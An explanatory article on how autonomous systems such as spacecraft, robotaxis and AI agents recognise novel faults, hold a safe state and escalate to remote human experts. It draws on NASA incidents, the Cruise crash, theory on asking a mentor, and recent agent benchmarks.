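# Escalating novel faults from autonomous systems to remote human experts

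## Novel faults and the people called to solve them

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that act for long stretches without a person steering them, such as spacecraft, driverless taxis, and software agents that write code or place orders. Their designers plan for faults by writing checklists for crews and building in automatic responses, which are usually enough. A novel fault is one that no existing procedure or programmed response covers, often because nobody knows what caused it.

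The on-scene system is whoever or whatever is at the fault and can act on it, such as a crew, a vehicle's software or an AI agent. When it can't solve the problem itself, it can turn to a remote expert, a person elsewhere who knows more about the failing system but sees it only through transmitted data and descriptions. Escalation means handing that person the decision or asking for advice on it. Pilots and astronauts have done this for decades, so most of the older evidence is about people escalating to other people. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from human spaceflight.

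### What makes a fault novel

Engineers call any departure from a spacecraft's expected behavior an anomaly, and many anomalies are harmless. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center identify the hardest ones as those that are unanticipated, urgent and of unknown origin (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023, *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*). An unanticipated fault has no prepared procedure. An urgent one affects a critical system or depletes an essential resource, and may soon cause harm. A fault of unknown origin must be diagnosed before anyone can sensibly choose a repair.

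A fault is novel when no procedure covers it, and usually its cause is unknown too. Its urgency determines how long there is to get help. A slow leak that nobody can trace is novel without being urgent. A cabin fire is urgent, but it isn't novel because crews drill for it.

The vast majority of spaceflight anomalies already have an engineered response, according to Wu, Parisi and colleagues in *Toward Enabling Safe Earth-Independent Mission Operations*. But response procedures are "one failure deep", as Vera (2025) says in *From Space to Street*, a talk on what deep-space missions can teach designers of autonomous vehicles. A typical procedure starts from one failure in a vehicle that otherwise works. It has no branch for a second failure, or for a familiar alarm with an unfamiliar cause. Engineers could not add every branch, because a vehicle with 1,000 parts that can fail has 499,500 possible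 pairs of failures in addition to 1,000 single ones.

*Extreme Problem Solving II* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs a fault on the International Space Station that written procedures could not resolve. On December 11, 2013, a cooling loop became too cold and its pump shut down automatically, which left roughly half the station's equipment at risk of overheating. Controllers on the ground started the procedure for recovering the pump within minutes. Half an hour later, the loop was still too cold because a valve was not responding correctly to their command to bypass the cooling completely. Days of workarounds failed, and astronauts eventually went outside and replaced the pump module.

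That spacewalk followed established procedures, as Wu and colleagues note. The diagnosis was new, but once the engineers had narrowed it down, NASA already knew how to make the repair. Valinia (2022), in *Safe Human Expeditions Beyond Low Earth Orbit (LEO)*, a report for the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, similarly says that when accidents happen in complex systems, the missing knowledge is usually somewhere in the organisation's records, but nobody has connected it to the problem. This is a large part of the case for calling experts, since they are the people most likely to find an answer that already exists.

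Better engineering reduces the number of faults but is not guaranteed to eliminate novel ones. Valinia, Folta and colleagues (2023), in *Risk trade-space analysis for safe human expeditions to Mars*, point out that reliability analysis, testing and added robustness address only known failure modes and known uncertainties.

### How often they happen

The eleven crewed Apollo missions produced 362 anomalies, of which NASA's analysts rated 35 as significant, or about three per mission. The total comes from the official mission reports. For the 35, Buckland, Parisi and colleagues (2022), in *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*, drew on incident cards from the Johnson Space Center safety office and a subject-matter expert's judgement. They report that on ten of the eleven flights, the crew relied heavily on real-time help from the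 ground during at least one anomaly.

Space station engineers log problems for follow-up in a database of "items for investigation". Parisi and colleagues counted 68 high-priority items from 2001 to 2019, of which 33 were vehicle faults that needed urgent diagnosis. That averages 1.7 a year, but the rate fell steeply over time. The station had three to four such faults a year in the first six years, which engineers call the burn-in phase. That leaves only about one a year afterward. The rate for a new vehicle on a short mission should therefore be closer to the early one.

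Other accounts differ slightly. Valinia and colleagues count 67 high-priority items, including the same 33 urgent ones. Panontin, Parisi and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Systems Integration Needs Analysis for On-board Anomaly Resolution During Earth Independent Operations*, also count 67 but attribute 35 to malfunctions in vehicle subsystems, which may be a slightly wider category than faults needing urgent diagnosis. The starting year varies between 2000 and 2002. These differences matter little, but the paper by Wu and colleagues contains a more important discrepancy. Its introduction describes all 67 as requiring urgent diagnosis, which doubles the rate, while its body uses 33. The lower figure recurs elsewhere, but these papers share most of their authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

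It is also unclear how many of the urgent incidents were novel in the strict sense. Parisi and colleagues say the station's 33 met all three criteria. Wu and colleagues describe a looser rule, under which an expert could rate an anomaly as significant if it met any one of several conditions, such as affecting power or life support. That rule could include a power failure already covered by a good checklist and leave out a puzzling but slow-developing fault in a minor system. The figures are best taken as a rough guide to how often a crewed spacecraft urgently needs expert diagnosis.

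The station averages 29 alarms a year of the class that calls for immediate action to prevent injury or damage, according to Valinia, but its crew faces an urgent novel fault less than twice a year. A system that treated every alarm as novel would therefore mostly be wrong.

### Who gets the call

Airlines keep maintenance control centres open around the clock. When a fault occurs in flight and the cockpit checklist does not resolve it, the pilots can use radio, satellite phone or datalink to contact a technician who has the aircraft's repair history and manuals to hand. If the technician cannot solve the problem, they can ask the manufacturer's support desk, which can pass the question to engineers who know the design. The captain still decides what to do with the aircraft.

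Mission control is much larger. Some 16 to 24 flight controllers sit in the front room, most of them responsible for a single subsystem or task, and more specialists work in back rooms. A separate engineering support room, the Mission Evaluation Room, brings in engineers from NASA and from Boeing, which built most of the American hardware on the station. Parisi and colleagues put the total at more than 80 experts across 22 disciplines. According to Tegler's *A Narrative Around the Details*, the support room also has case studies and lessons-learned databases on every significant anomaly in the station's two decades. For a major event, NASA forms an extra group, known as Team 4 because it amounts to a fourth shift, which works only on that event while the regular controllers staff the consoles.

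This arrangement is a poor model for the others in one respect. Buckland and colleagues explain that station crews do not usually see the telemetry that the ground monitors, so the experts tend to notice a fault first and can often command the vehicle themselves. During the cooling failure, nobody on board had to decide whether to ask for help, and the experts told the crew to carry on with the day's work.

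A doctor on the ground, by contrast, learns of a problem only when somebody calls. *Effectiveness of Telemedicine and Teledentistry after the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes one such service, International SOS, whose emergency physicians advise aircraft by satellite telephone at any hour. The same article gives Lufthansa's figures as 10 to 15 medical incidents a day on about 1,700 flights, or under one per cent. *Approaches to Medical Emergencies on Commercial Flights* reports a higher rate of 3,555 events on 131,890 flight sectors in a year, or 2.7 per cent. Differences in what airlines record presumably explain some of the gap. Most of these illnesses are familiar to medicine but beyond the expertise of the people on board, and the doctor has to rely on those people to examine and treat the patient. The case is therefore relevant to escalation even where the fault is not novel.

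Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants whom the car's software can consult when it cannot interpret a scene. Waymo, the largest American operator, had about 70 of them on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026). They advise the car but do not steer it. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their cars need help, and none disclosed the figure, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), so the rate cannot be compared with NASA's 1.7 a year.

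In the newest arrangement, an AI agent pauses to ask its user. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) notes that coding agents such as Claude Code ship with a tool for asking a person questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives the example of a procurement manager whose agents each handle a different purchase. One agent lacks a specification, which it might find in old orders or might have to get from the manager. This is more a gap in the instructions than a fault. The manager may know less about purchasing software than the agent does, but has knowledge that nobody wrote down.

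### Response time and time to effect

Whether any of these people can help in time depends on two quantities. Time to effect is how long the system has before the fault causes harm if nobody does anything. Response time runs from the request to a usable answer, and it has three parts:

response time = transmission (both ways) + queueing + diagnosis

Help arrives in time only if the response time plus the time to carry out the advice is shorter than the time to effect.

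The largest part of the response time differs by field. Transmission delay is negligible in low Earth orbit, but a signal to Mars can take more than twenty minutes each way. The delay is also short for robotaxis. Waymo gave medians of about 150 milliseconds one way from its American centres and 250 from those abroad, according to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive*. Nearly all of the response time must therefore go to waiting for a free assistant and to that person understanding the scene. Mission control has almost no queue, because a specialist for each system is already at a console. An AI agent's question may have to wait while its user answers several other agents.

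Diagnosis time varies most. Lightning struck Apollo 12 twice in the first minute after launch and scrambled its telemetry, and within a few minutes one flight controller had recognised the pattern and named the switch to throw. The station's cooling valve kept engineers busy for days. Nobody can know when asking for help whether a problem will take minutes or days, so response time is hard to predict for the faults where it matters.

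Time to effect is also an estimate, and one fault may have several. In the cooling failure, the ground had to restart the pump within the first few hours and protect the hottest equipment even sooner. The valve could wait for days because controllers moved critical equipment to the second cooling loop and switched other equipment off, but one more failure would then have left the station with no cooling. Sometimes the mission plan sets the deadline rather than physics. When an engine on Apollo 16 behaved oddly in lunar orbit, the ground had five more revolutions to understand the problem or call off the landing.

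### When the on-scene system is software

Response time is calculated the same way for a machine as for a crew, but much else differs, starting with what the expert can learn from the scene. The crew of Apollo 13 heard a bang and, some minutes later, saw gas venting into space. On Apollo 14, the ground asked the crew to tap the panel around a switch, and the result helped point to loose metal inside it. Vera calls crews "sensors and hypothesis generators". Software has only the sensors that its designers installed where they expected trouble. A robotaxi can report a burning smell to a remote assistant only if it has a detector for it.

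Software has its own advantages. It can read all its internal data at full rate, whereas the space station sends down only about 30,000 of the 300,000 readings it generates every ten seconds. Software can also keep working while it waits for a response. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* proposes that an agent keep searching after it asks a question and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. Waymo says its cars resolve most of their requests before a human responds.

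The spaceflight record cannot show how well software would diagnose a novel fault by itself, because people on the ground did nearly all the diagnosing. Those missions also relied on people to notice when the procedures had stopped working. A puzzled astronaut can call for help without being programmed to, but software calls only if its design or training lets it detect that its prepared responses have run out. Giving it a tool for asking does not give it that judgement. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* tests for it by withholding information that agents need and measuring whether they notice, and reports that the agents' main limitation is their judgement about when to ask, not their ability to do the work.

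## Recognising that no procedure fits

Every procedure depends on assumptions about which part has failed, what still works and what the vehicle is doing. Recognising a novel fault means noticing that one of those assumptions is false. This is harder than noticing that something is wrong, because an alarm shows that a reading has crossed a limit but not whether the checklist filed under that alarm suits the cause.

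Pilots often face this problem. Burian and Barshi (2003), in *Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, reviewed 107 reports that pilots filed with the voluntary US Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1999 and 2000. Only 22 described "textbook" emergencies, generally single malfunctions that crews had practised in the simulator and that had well-written checklists. Crews handled 25 of the 107 situations well, and most of those were textbook cases. The figures don't give a rate for everyday flying, since pilots may be more likely to report an awkward emergency than a smooth one.

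### Three recognition errors

A crew or a program can miss a fault, mistake a novel fault for a familiar one, or treat a routine fault as novel.

Faults tend to go unnoticed when the readings look plausible. One crew in the review lost both generators, and their main flight instruments froze at their last values. The pilots noticed, but software that checks only whether a value is within limits would accept a frozen one indefinitely. Better signs of a fault are a reading that stays constant when it should vary, a slow drift within limits, or two instruments that show different values for the same quantity. People also miss faults by explaining them away. One captain heard a loud noise while taxiing, and his cabin crew smelled rubber. He attributed both to driving over the runway lights, took off, and later turned back.

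A false match occurs when a novel fault resembles a known one and the crew follows the procedure for the known fault. Each step of a procedure should have a stated effect, such as pressure recovering once a valve closes. If that effect doesn't occur, that is evidence against the diagnosis. A warning that returns after the crew has cleared it is also evidence against the diagnosis, as is an indication that the supposed fault could not produce. One pilot reset a failed wing anti-icing system, saw it fail again and diverted to another airport. Another ran a checklist six times in a row for landing gear that wouldn't extend. Repeating a procedure can be sensible if someone may have made a mistake the first time, but Burian and Barshi found that many pilots had no guidance on when to stop. A procedure can also fit the fault but not the circumstances. One crew lost hydraulic pressure on the ground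 and used a checklist written only for flight, and the aircraft ran off the end of the taxiway.

Treating a routine fault as novel wastes expert time and can halt work that was safe to continue. This mistake is more likely when a known fault explains every symptom, when nobody has tried the matching checklist, or when that checklist is in another manual. Several pilots described searching two or three documents for the right page. A history of false alarms also suggests a routine fault, but relying on it is risky. One pilot warned that repeated false smoke alarms from a cargo compartment would lead some crews to ignore a real one.

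### EVA 23

On July 16, 2013, water leaked into the helmet of European astronaut Luca Parmitano during extravehicular activity (EVA) 23, a spacewalk from the International Space Station, and he could have drowned. NASA's mishap report, *International Space Station (ISS) EVA Suit Water Intrusion* (2013), concludes that the same suit had failed a week earlier and that the team had misdiagnosed the failure.

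After EVA 22, on July 9, the crew took off Parmitano's helmet and found between half a litre and a litre of water. His partner, Chris Cassidy, had seen none when the two were face to face at the airlock hatch. They concluded that the water had entered the helmet while the airlock was refilling with air, when Parmitano was leaning forward and could have squeezed his drink bag with his chest and opened its valve with his chin. The ground team accepted this explanation and told the crew to use a new bag. Many people in the spacewalk community believed that drink bags leaked, but the investigators found no record of one releasing more than droplets during a spacewalk.

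A misheard answer made a leaking drink bag seem a more convincing explanation. Landon recounts in *Emergency Response Coordination in Space* that a flight controller asked Parmitano whether he had drunk much of the water. He answered "I didn't drink it all", but Mission Control heard "I didn't drink at all" and so had reason to think the bag had been full. A full bag held about a litre, which could account for the water the crew had found. Controllers also expected a formal anomaly investigation to take a lot of effort and find nothing, and the next spacewalk was only a week away.

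The main events of EVA 23, with the times from the mishap report, were these:

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:57 | The spacewalk begins. |
| 12:35 | The carbon dioxide sensor in Parmitano's suit goes off the top of its scale. |
| 12:41 | Parmitano reports a lot of water on the back of his head and doubts that it comes from the bag. |
| 12:44 | One controller suggests to another that it may come from the ventilation port. |
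| 12:46 | Parmitano, questioned about the source, says his only guess is the bag. |
| 12:51 | He reports that the leak is not from the bag and is increasing. |
| 12:52 | He drinks what remains in the bag. |
| 12:53 | Cassidy estimates that there is half a litre of water behind Parmitano's head. |
| 12:54 | The flight director discusses the empty bag as the likely source. |
| 12:57–13:00 | Crew and controllers consider sweat, urine, the water tanks and the cooling garment. |
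| 13:05 | Mission Control ends the spacewalk. |
| 13:38 | Parmitano's helmet comes off. |

By NASA's count, roughly 23 minutes passed between the first report of water and the order to end the spacewalk. The order was to "terminate", which means an orderly return, rather than the faster "abort". On the way back, water covered Parmitano's eyes, nose and ears, his radio began to cut out, and the sun set. He found the airlock by feeling along his safety tether. Hansen, who chaired the investigation, reports in *ISS EVA 23 Lessons Learned* (2019) that the ground team did not know how much danger he had been in until a debriefing several hours later.

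There was evidence against the drink bag from the start. Moisture sometimes disables the carbon dioxide sensor, but almost always near the end of a long spacewalk, and this sensor failed after 38 minutes. Parmitano's first report cast doubt on the bag and his third ruled it out. The investigators also note that the team probably never asked how warm the water was.

The false match delayed the diagnosis and also led the team to misjudge the time to effect. A leaking drink bag can release only about a litre, so the team expected a nuisance that would stop on its own. The life-support backpack could have released more than four litres.

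The water came from a blocked separator, a spinning drum that removes moisture from the suit's air. The water spilled into the ventilation loop, which blows air into the helmet. According to Hansen, the final cause of the blockage was silica from contaminated filter beds that crews used to clean the suit's cooling water. Engineers had assumed from ground tests that so much water would stall the fan. In weightlessness, the water apparently clung to the walls of the fan housing and flowed past the fan.

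NASA's catalogue of the suit's failure modes already included a discharge of up to ten pounds of water into the suit, but it listed the consequence as a fogged helmet. The checklist on the astronauts' cuffs had an entry for excessive water in the helmet, but its only instruction was to contact Mission Control, which had no flight rule for it. The crew escalated promptly, but the experts they reached had accepted the same wrong explanation a week before.

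NASA responded quite differently to a later leak. In March 2022 the crew found a thin film of water, eight to ten inches across, in a helmet after EVA 80. *ISS EVA80 EMU Water in the Helmet Failure and Associated Analytical Response* describes the investigation that followed, which aimed to let spacewalks resume as soon as possible. The most likely cause was moisture carried over from the suit's cooling unit, a source that controllers had regarded as normal before 2013. The caution was still reasonable, because nobody could have known the cause beforehand, but it meant suspending spacewalks over what was probably a familiar fault.

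### How software can detect novelty

The most direct method is to measure distance from known cases. The software stores past situations as lists of numbers, finds the one nearest to the present situation, and flags the present situation as new if the distance exceeds a limit. The result depends heavily on which numbers the designers choose. If the list contains only the amount of water in the helmet, a leaking drink bag and a blocked separator look almost identical. Adding the water's temperature and the time at which the sensor failed could distinguish them.

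Engineers can also train several models on the same data from different random starting points. The models tend to agree on inputs that resemble the data and may diverge on inputs that don't, so disagreement is a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence that an input is familiar, because models trained on the same data can share the same gap, much as the crew and the ground team shared the same mistaken view about the drink bag.

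Software can also predict the result of each action and compare the prediction with what happens. This can catch a fault that looks familiar but behaves differently, much as an operator might notice that a checklist step had no effect. But it does so only after the system has acted, or waited, on the wrong diagnosis.

Many classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, also attach a confidence score to each answer. The score can be high even when the input is unlike anything in the training data. Typically the program computes a raw score for every category and converts the raw scores into shares that add up to one:

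confidence in a category = exp(its raw score) / sum of exp(raw score) over all categories

Suppose a classifier has three categories for water in a helmet: drink bag, sweat and cooling garment. Raw scores of 6, 2 and 1 give the drink bag a confidence of about 98 per cent. Raw scores of 1, −3 and −4 give the same figure, because only the differences between scores matter. Confidence therefore measures how much better one category fits than the others, so it can be high even when the cause is a blocked separator, which has no category. In many neural networks the raw scores also grow more extreme far from the training data, so a more unusual input can receive a more confident answer. A system that asks for help only when its confidence falls below a threshold can therefore fail to ask about the inputs where help is most needed.

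### When asking a mentor is provably safe

If a system can measure how unfamiliar a situation is, it could act by itself in familiar ones and ask for help with the rest. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) work out when such a rule is provably safe.

In their model, an agent meets a sequence of T situations. In each one, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the action the mentor would take. Each action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, at that step. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding it throughout the sequence. The agent never sees the payoffs, so it can learn only from the mentor. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

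The assumption that lets knowledge carry over is called local generalization. Suppose the agent is in situation x and knows what the mentor did in a similar situation x′. Using that action in x may be worse than using the mentor's action for x itself, but only by a limited amount:

difference in payoff ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Here L is a fixed constant that the agent does not need to know. In plain terms, advice for one situation works nearly as well in a nearly identical one.

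The algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have matched the mentor's answers. It queries the mentor at random now and then to keep the weights accurate. It also queries whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier query that the mentor answered with the action the agent is about to take. The weighting limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance rule limits how bad each one can be, because the agent acts alone only when it is close to a case where the mentor chose the same action.

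With this algorithm, regret and the share of steps that need a question both approach zero as T grows. The rate depends on n, the number of measurements that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With one measurement and a million steps, the bounds are about 0.01 for regret and 100,000 questions, or one step in ten. With ten measurements, they are about 0.52 and 720,000. These are worst-case bounds and a real system might do much better, but they guarantee little for a vehicle with hundreds of sensors.

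The guarantee also requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn by standard methods. Without that restriction, an agent that rarely asks for help is nearly certain, in the worst case, to eventually cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided, even if local generalization holds. The proof divides the range of situations into many small sections and makes the right action in each one independent of its neighbours, so an agent that asks about only a few sections must guess in the others.

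Without local generalization, any departure from the mentor's choice can be catastrophic, however familiar the situation looks, so the agent must make no mistakes at all. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent cannot achieve this while its questions to the mentor become rare, even when the mentor's policy is simple. EVA 23 came close to this case. The leak resembled a harmless one in the features the team was paying attention to, but the right response was to go inside immediately.

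Regret measures the agent only against its mentor, so an agent with no regret is exactly as safe as that mentor. The ground team first recommended that Parmitano keep working, and an agent with no regret relative to that team would have kept working too. The mentor in the model also answers immediately, which no remote expert does.

The first model compares the agent's performance with the mentor's on the same sequence of situations, even if the mentor's actions would have led to different ones. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) relax this limit in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, where actions can change which situations come next, sometimes permanently. They again rely on carrying knowledge over between similar states, and prove that the agent can earn high reward while its questions become rare.

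### Whether AI agents notice

Agents built on language models usually have no explicit measure of distance, so they have to infer from the results of their own actions that something has changed. Tests from 2026 suggest that they often see the evidence without using it. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) places agents in environments with hidden rules, then changes a rule unannounced, leaving falling performance as the only clue. The agents often reasoned well from informative evidence once they had it, but they struggled to seek out the right evidence and to recognise when what they had learned earlier no longer held.

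Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested whether agents react to a surprise that would help them. They left complete solutions where the agents could find them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done by typing commands, agents found the solutions in 79 to 81 per cent of runs but used them in only 37 to 50 per cent. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, agents saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in over 90 per cent of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7 per cent. Some agents may have avoided the command because using it looked like cheating, so the figures probably overstate how often agents failed to take in what they saw.

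In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing agents on a novel fault. They took tasks that an agent had already solved, identified something the solution relied on, and changed it without telling the agents. For example, a folder that the solution wrote to might become read-only. They kept only altered tasks that could still be solved. On one of three task sets, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1 to 53.4 per cent. GPT-5.5, the best of them on the original tasks, fell from 97.0 to 74.5 per cent. Skill on the original tasks was a poor guide to the size of the drop. GPT-5.4-mini started slightly ahead of Kimi-2.6, at 94.5 per cent against 92.7, but ended well behind it, at 61.9 against 74.7.

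Models that noticed the change did not always revise their strategy. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised it in about 80 per cent of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5 per cent and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1 per cent. The weaker models more often retried an approach that had already failed. A judge based on GPT-5.5 assigned these labels, so the comparison warrants some caution.

This test cannot show whether the agents would have escalated, because they had nobody to ask. But when Singh and colleagues told the agents at the outset exactly what had changed, without saying what to do about it, the agents recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost performance on average. A remote expert who could identify the change might therefore help an agent recover much of its lost performance, though the expert's answer would usually come later and be less certain.

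Training can also help if it includes changed conditions. Ordinary training on terminal tasks made a small model, Qwen3-8B, better at both the original and the altered tasks, but widened the gap between its success rates on the two from 29.2 to 45.8 percentage points. When half the training tasks were altered versions of the other half, its success rate on new altered tasks rose from 11.1 to 29.5 per cent. It reached 37.9 per cent when the model also had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying.

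## Holding the system safe while help is sought

Help for a novel fault takes time to arrive. A system can stay safe while it waits by entering a holding state, such as a spacecraft's safe mode. This lengthens the time to effect, the time before the fault causes harm, ideally from minutes to days.

A good holding state stops the harm from growing, keeps power and communication alive, preserves evidence for the expert and keeps as many repair options open as possible. These aims can conflict, so designers have to rank them beforehand. For example, switching off a computer may stop the damage but erase the memory that shows what went wrong. For spacecraft, *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, puts safe hardware first, then the ability to receive commands, then the ability to send data. It is reasonable to put receiving before sending, because engineers may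 be able to fix the transmitter of a spacecraft that can still receive commands, but they can't help one that can only transmit.

### Inside a spacecraft's safe mode

Monitoring programs on the spacecraft compare readings such as temperature and voltage with set limits. Morgan (2011), in *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*, explains that some monitors act only after several bad readings in a row, so that a momentary glitch doesn't trigger a response. The software tries mild remedies first where it can, such as switching to a backup unit. If it needs the ground's help, it enters safe mode, which typically has four steps:

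1. The computer cancels the stored list of commands it was carrying out.
2. It switches off the science instruments and anything else the craft can survive without, often including the main engine.
3. It turns the craft so that any solar panels face the Sun and no part gets too hot or too cold.
4. It usually changes to a low-gain antenna, which needs little aiming but carries little data, then sends engineering readings and listens for commands.

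None of these steps depends on knowing the cause of the fault, which is why safe mode is useful for novel faults.

The data rate can be very low. The Saturn orbiter Cassini sent 5 bits per second in safe mode, so a message of 1,000 characters would take nearly half an hour. The ground team uses the first readings to confirm the craft's condition and find out which monitor triggered. It then raises the data rate, diagnoses the fault, turns equipment back on and restarts the commands. When the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter rebooted unexpectedly in February 2009, its team increased the rate more than 10,000-fold the same day, according to JPL's *Orbiter puts itself into precautionary mode*.

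JPL advises against letting a spacecraft restart a cancelled command list by itself. Morgan's list of Cassini's first six entries into safe mode supports this. Operators' mistakes in the commands Cassini was running caused two of them, cosmic rays caused two, and a misaligned star sensor and an oversensitive setting caused one each.

A spacecraft that can't receive commands has to try to restore contact itself. Cassini had a timer that restarted whenever a command arrived. If several days passed without one, the software treated this as a fault on board. It put the spacecraft into safe mode and waited 15 hours for the ground to make contact. Then it swapped parts of the radio system for their backups, pausing five to seven hours after each change so that the ground could try again. After almost six days it switched to the backup computer and repeated the process, until a command got through.

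### How often it happens and how long it lasts

The best record is a database that Imken and colleagues at JPL published in 2018, covering 240 safe-mode entries by 21 interplanetary spacecraft. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019), in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, fitted the times between entries with a Weibull distribution, a curve that engineers often use for failures:

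chance of another entry within t days = 1 − exp(−(t / 227.9)^0.867)

The average gap between safe-mode entries is 245 days, but half the gaps are shorter than about 150. Because the exponent is below 1, the risk is highest soon after the previous entry and then declines. Some of this clustering may come from pooling reliable and unreliable spacecraft. Individual craft do differ. The Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter had four safe-mode events by early September 2009, according to JPL's *Preventive Care Continues; Science on Hold* (2009), while Cassini had only two in more than six years at Saturn, according to JPL's *Engineers assessing Cassini spacecraft*.

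Recovery from safe mode takes about 56 hours on average, and more than 70 per cent of recoveries finish within 72 hours. The best-fitting curve includes a second group, about 5 per cent of recoveries, that takes around nine days. JPL designs safe mode to last two weeks, which leaves a comfortable margin. However, controllers may not notice that a spacecraft has entered safe mode until the next scheduled contact, and in simulating a Mars orbiter, Pujari and colleagues allowed for contacts three days apart. Their model leaves out cases where one safe-mode entry leads to another.

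Even when the craft is safe, waiting can mean missed observations. JPL's *NASA's Juno mission exits safe mode, performs trim maneuver* reports that the Jupiter orbiter Juno entered safe mode on October 18, 2016, after its computer rebooted, and left it six days later. In the meantime, it made a close pass of Jupiter with its instruments off.

Spacecraft with electric engines can lose more from an outage because their engines are weak and must run for weeks or months at a time. Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019) uses the JPL data to simulate a year-long flight to Venus under continuous thrust, in which two interruptions were more likely than none. *Robust Halo Orbit Stationkeeping Under Missed Thrust Events and Maneuver Execution Errors* (2026) finds that longer recoveries increase the fuel needed to stay in orbit. In a low-thrust case between the Earth and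 the Moon, its method could not find a workable plan when recovery took longer. One remedy is to plan a new route after each outage. *One Neural Operator for Re-planning Low-Thrust Cislunar Transfers after Thrust Outages* (2026) presents a neural network that does this and estimates whether the craft can still arrive on time.

Cassini's two-week allowance became too long once the spacecraft reached Saturn. Each orbit required three small course corrections, and missing them could take the spacecraft off its planned tour of the moons. Engineers therefore added a step that switched to the main antenna an hour after safe mode began, which raised the data rate from 5 to 1,896 bits per second. Still, the team once had to make an unusually large correction before it had finished restoring the spacecraft, according to The Planetary Society's *Update on Cassini's safing situation*.

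### When stopping loses the mission

Safe mode works only when the craft can coast safely. A craft arriving at a planet usually can't, because it is moving too fast for the planet's gravity to hold it and will fly past unless it fires its engine near closest approach. A lander falling through an atmosphere also has no stable state to wait in.

NASA calls such moments critical events, which Hayden and Tumer (2005), in *Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events*, define as events that must succeed for the mission to meet its goals. Under JPL's guide, completing the event takes priority over the safety of the spacecraft. Fault protection still operates, but its purpose is to keep the event going, for example by switching to a backup unit. Designers may also disable some monitors so that a false alarm can't interrupt the event. Controllers on Earth can't take over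 this job at long range. Harwood (2004), in *Cassini 'go' for Saturn orbit insertion burn*, reports that Cassini's engine had to fire for 96 minutes to enter orbit around Saturn. A signal took about three hours to reach Earth and return.

Stopping can make a system miss its goal, as it did with Japan's Akatsuki probe. On December 7, 2010, Akatsuki began a 12-minute engine firing to enter orbit around Venus. According to the timeline in the Planetary Society's *Akatsuki update*, fuel pressure fell slowly from the start. At 152 seconds the thrust dropped sharply and the craft swung 42 degrees off balance. Six seconds later an automatic emergency action closed a propellant valve and stopped the engine, and Akatsuki flew past Venus. Early reports, including Scientific American's *False dawn for Japan's Venus mission*, said safe mode had shut off the engine, but in the timeline the craft entered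 safe mode more than three minutes after the engine stopped.

The shutdown may still have been the right choice, because the engine was failing and a longer firing might have wrecked the craft. Akatsuki survived, and in December 2015 it reached orbit around Venus using its small thrusters. Completing the event should take priority only while the system has a reasonable chance of success, and stopping does less harm when a second attempt is possible, even five years later.

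A false alarm made NASA's NEAR probe abort its engine firing on the way into orbit around the asteroid Eros. The engine's normal start-up jolt had exceeded a safety limit that engineers had set too low. Hayden and Tumer write that the script for aborting the firing lacked a command, so the craft tumbled and fired its thrusters thousands of times, wasting fuel.

### The Cruise pull-over

Robotaxis also have a default safe action, which is to try to reach a "minimal risk condition" when something goes wrong. This is the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. On October 2, 2023, a car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco while trying to make such a stop.

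*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, a legal review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the consultancy Exponent. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors. Koopman advises readers to assume the reports show Cruise as favourably as possible, which makes the damaging details more credible.

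A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped less than two seconds after the impact, with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour, until the software detected that a wheel was slipping and stopped the car. Without that check, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

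The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and a mapping error also contributed to the decision to move. The car had lost track of the woman, although a side camera showed her legs throughout. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, but the system was not designed to handle a person under the car.

Stopping in its lane had already put the car in a holding state, but it then left that state for one that is normally safer. Staff at a remote assistance centre connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them, and that no car should move after a collision until it has located every pedestrian, including anyone who might be underneath it.

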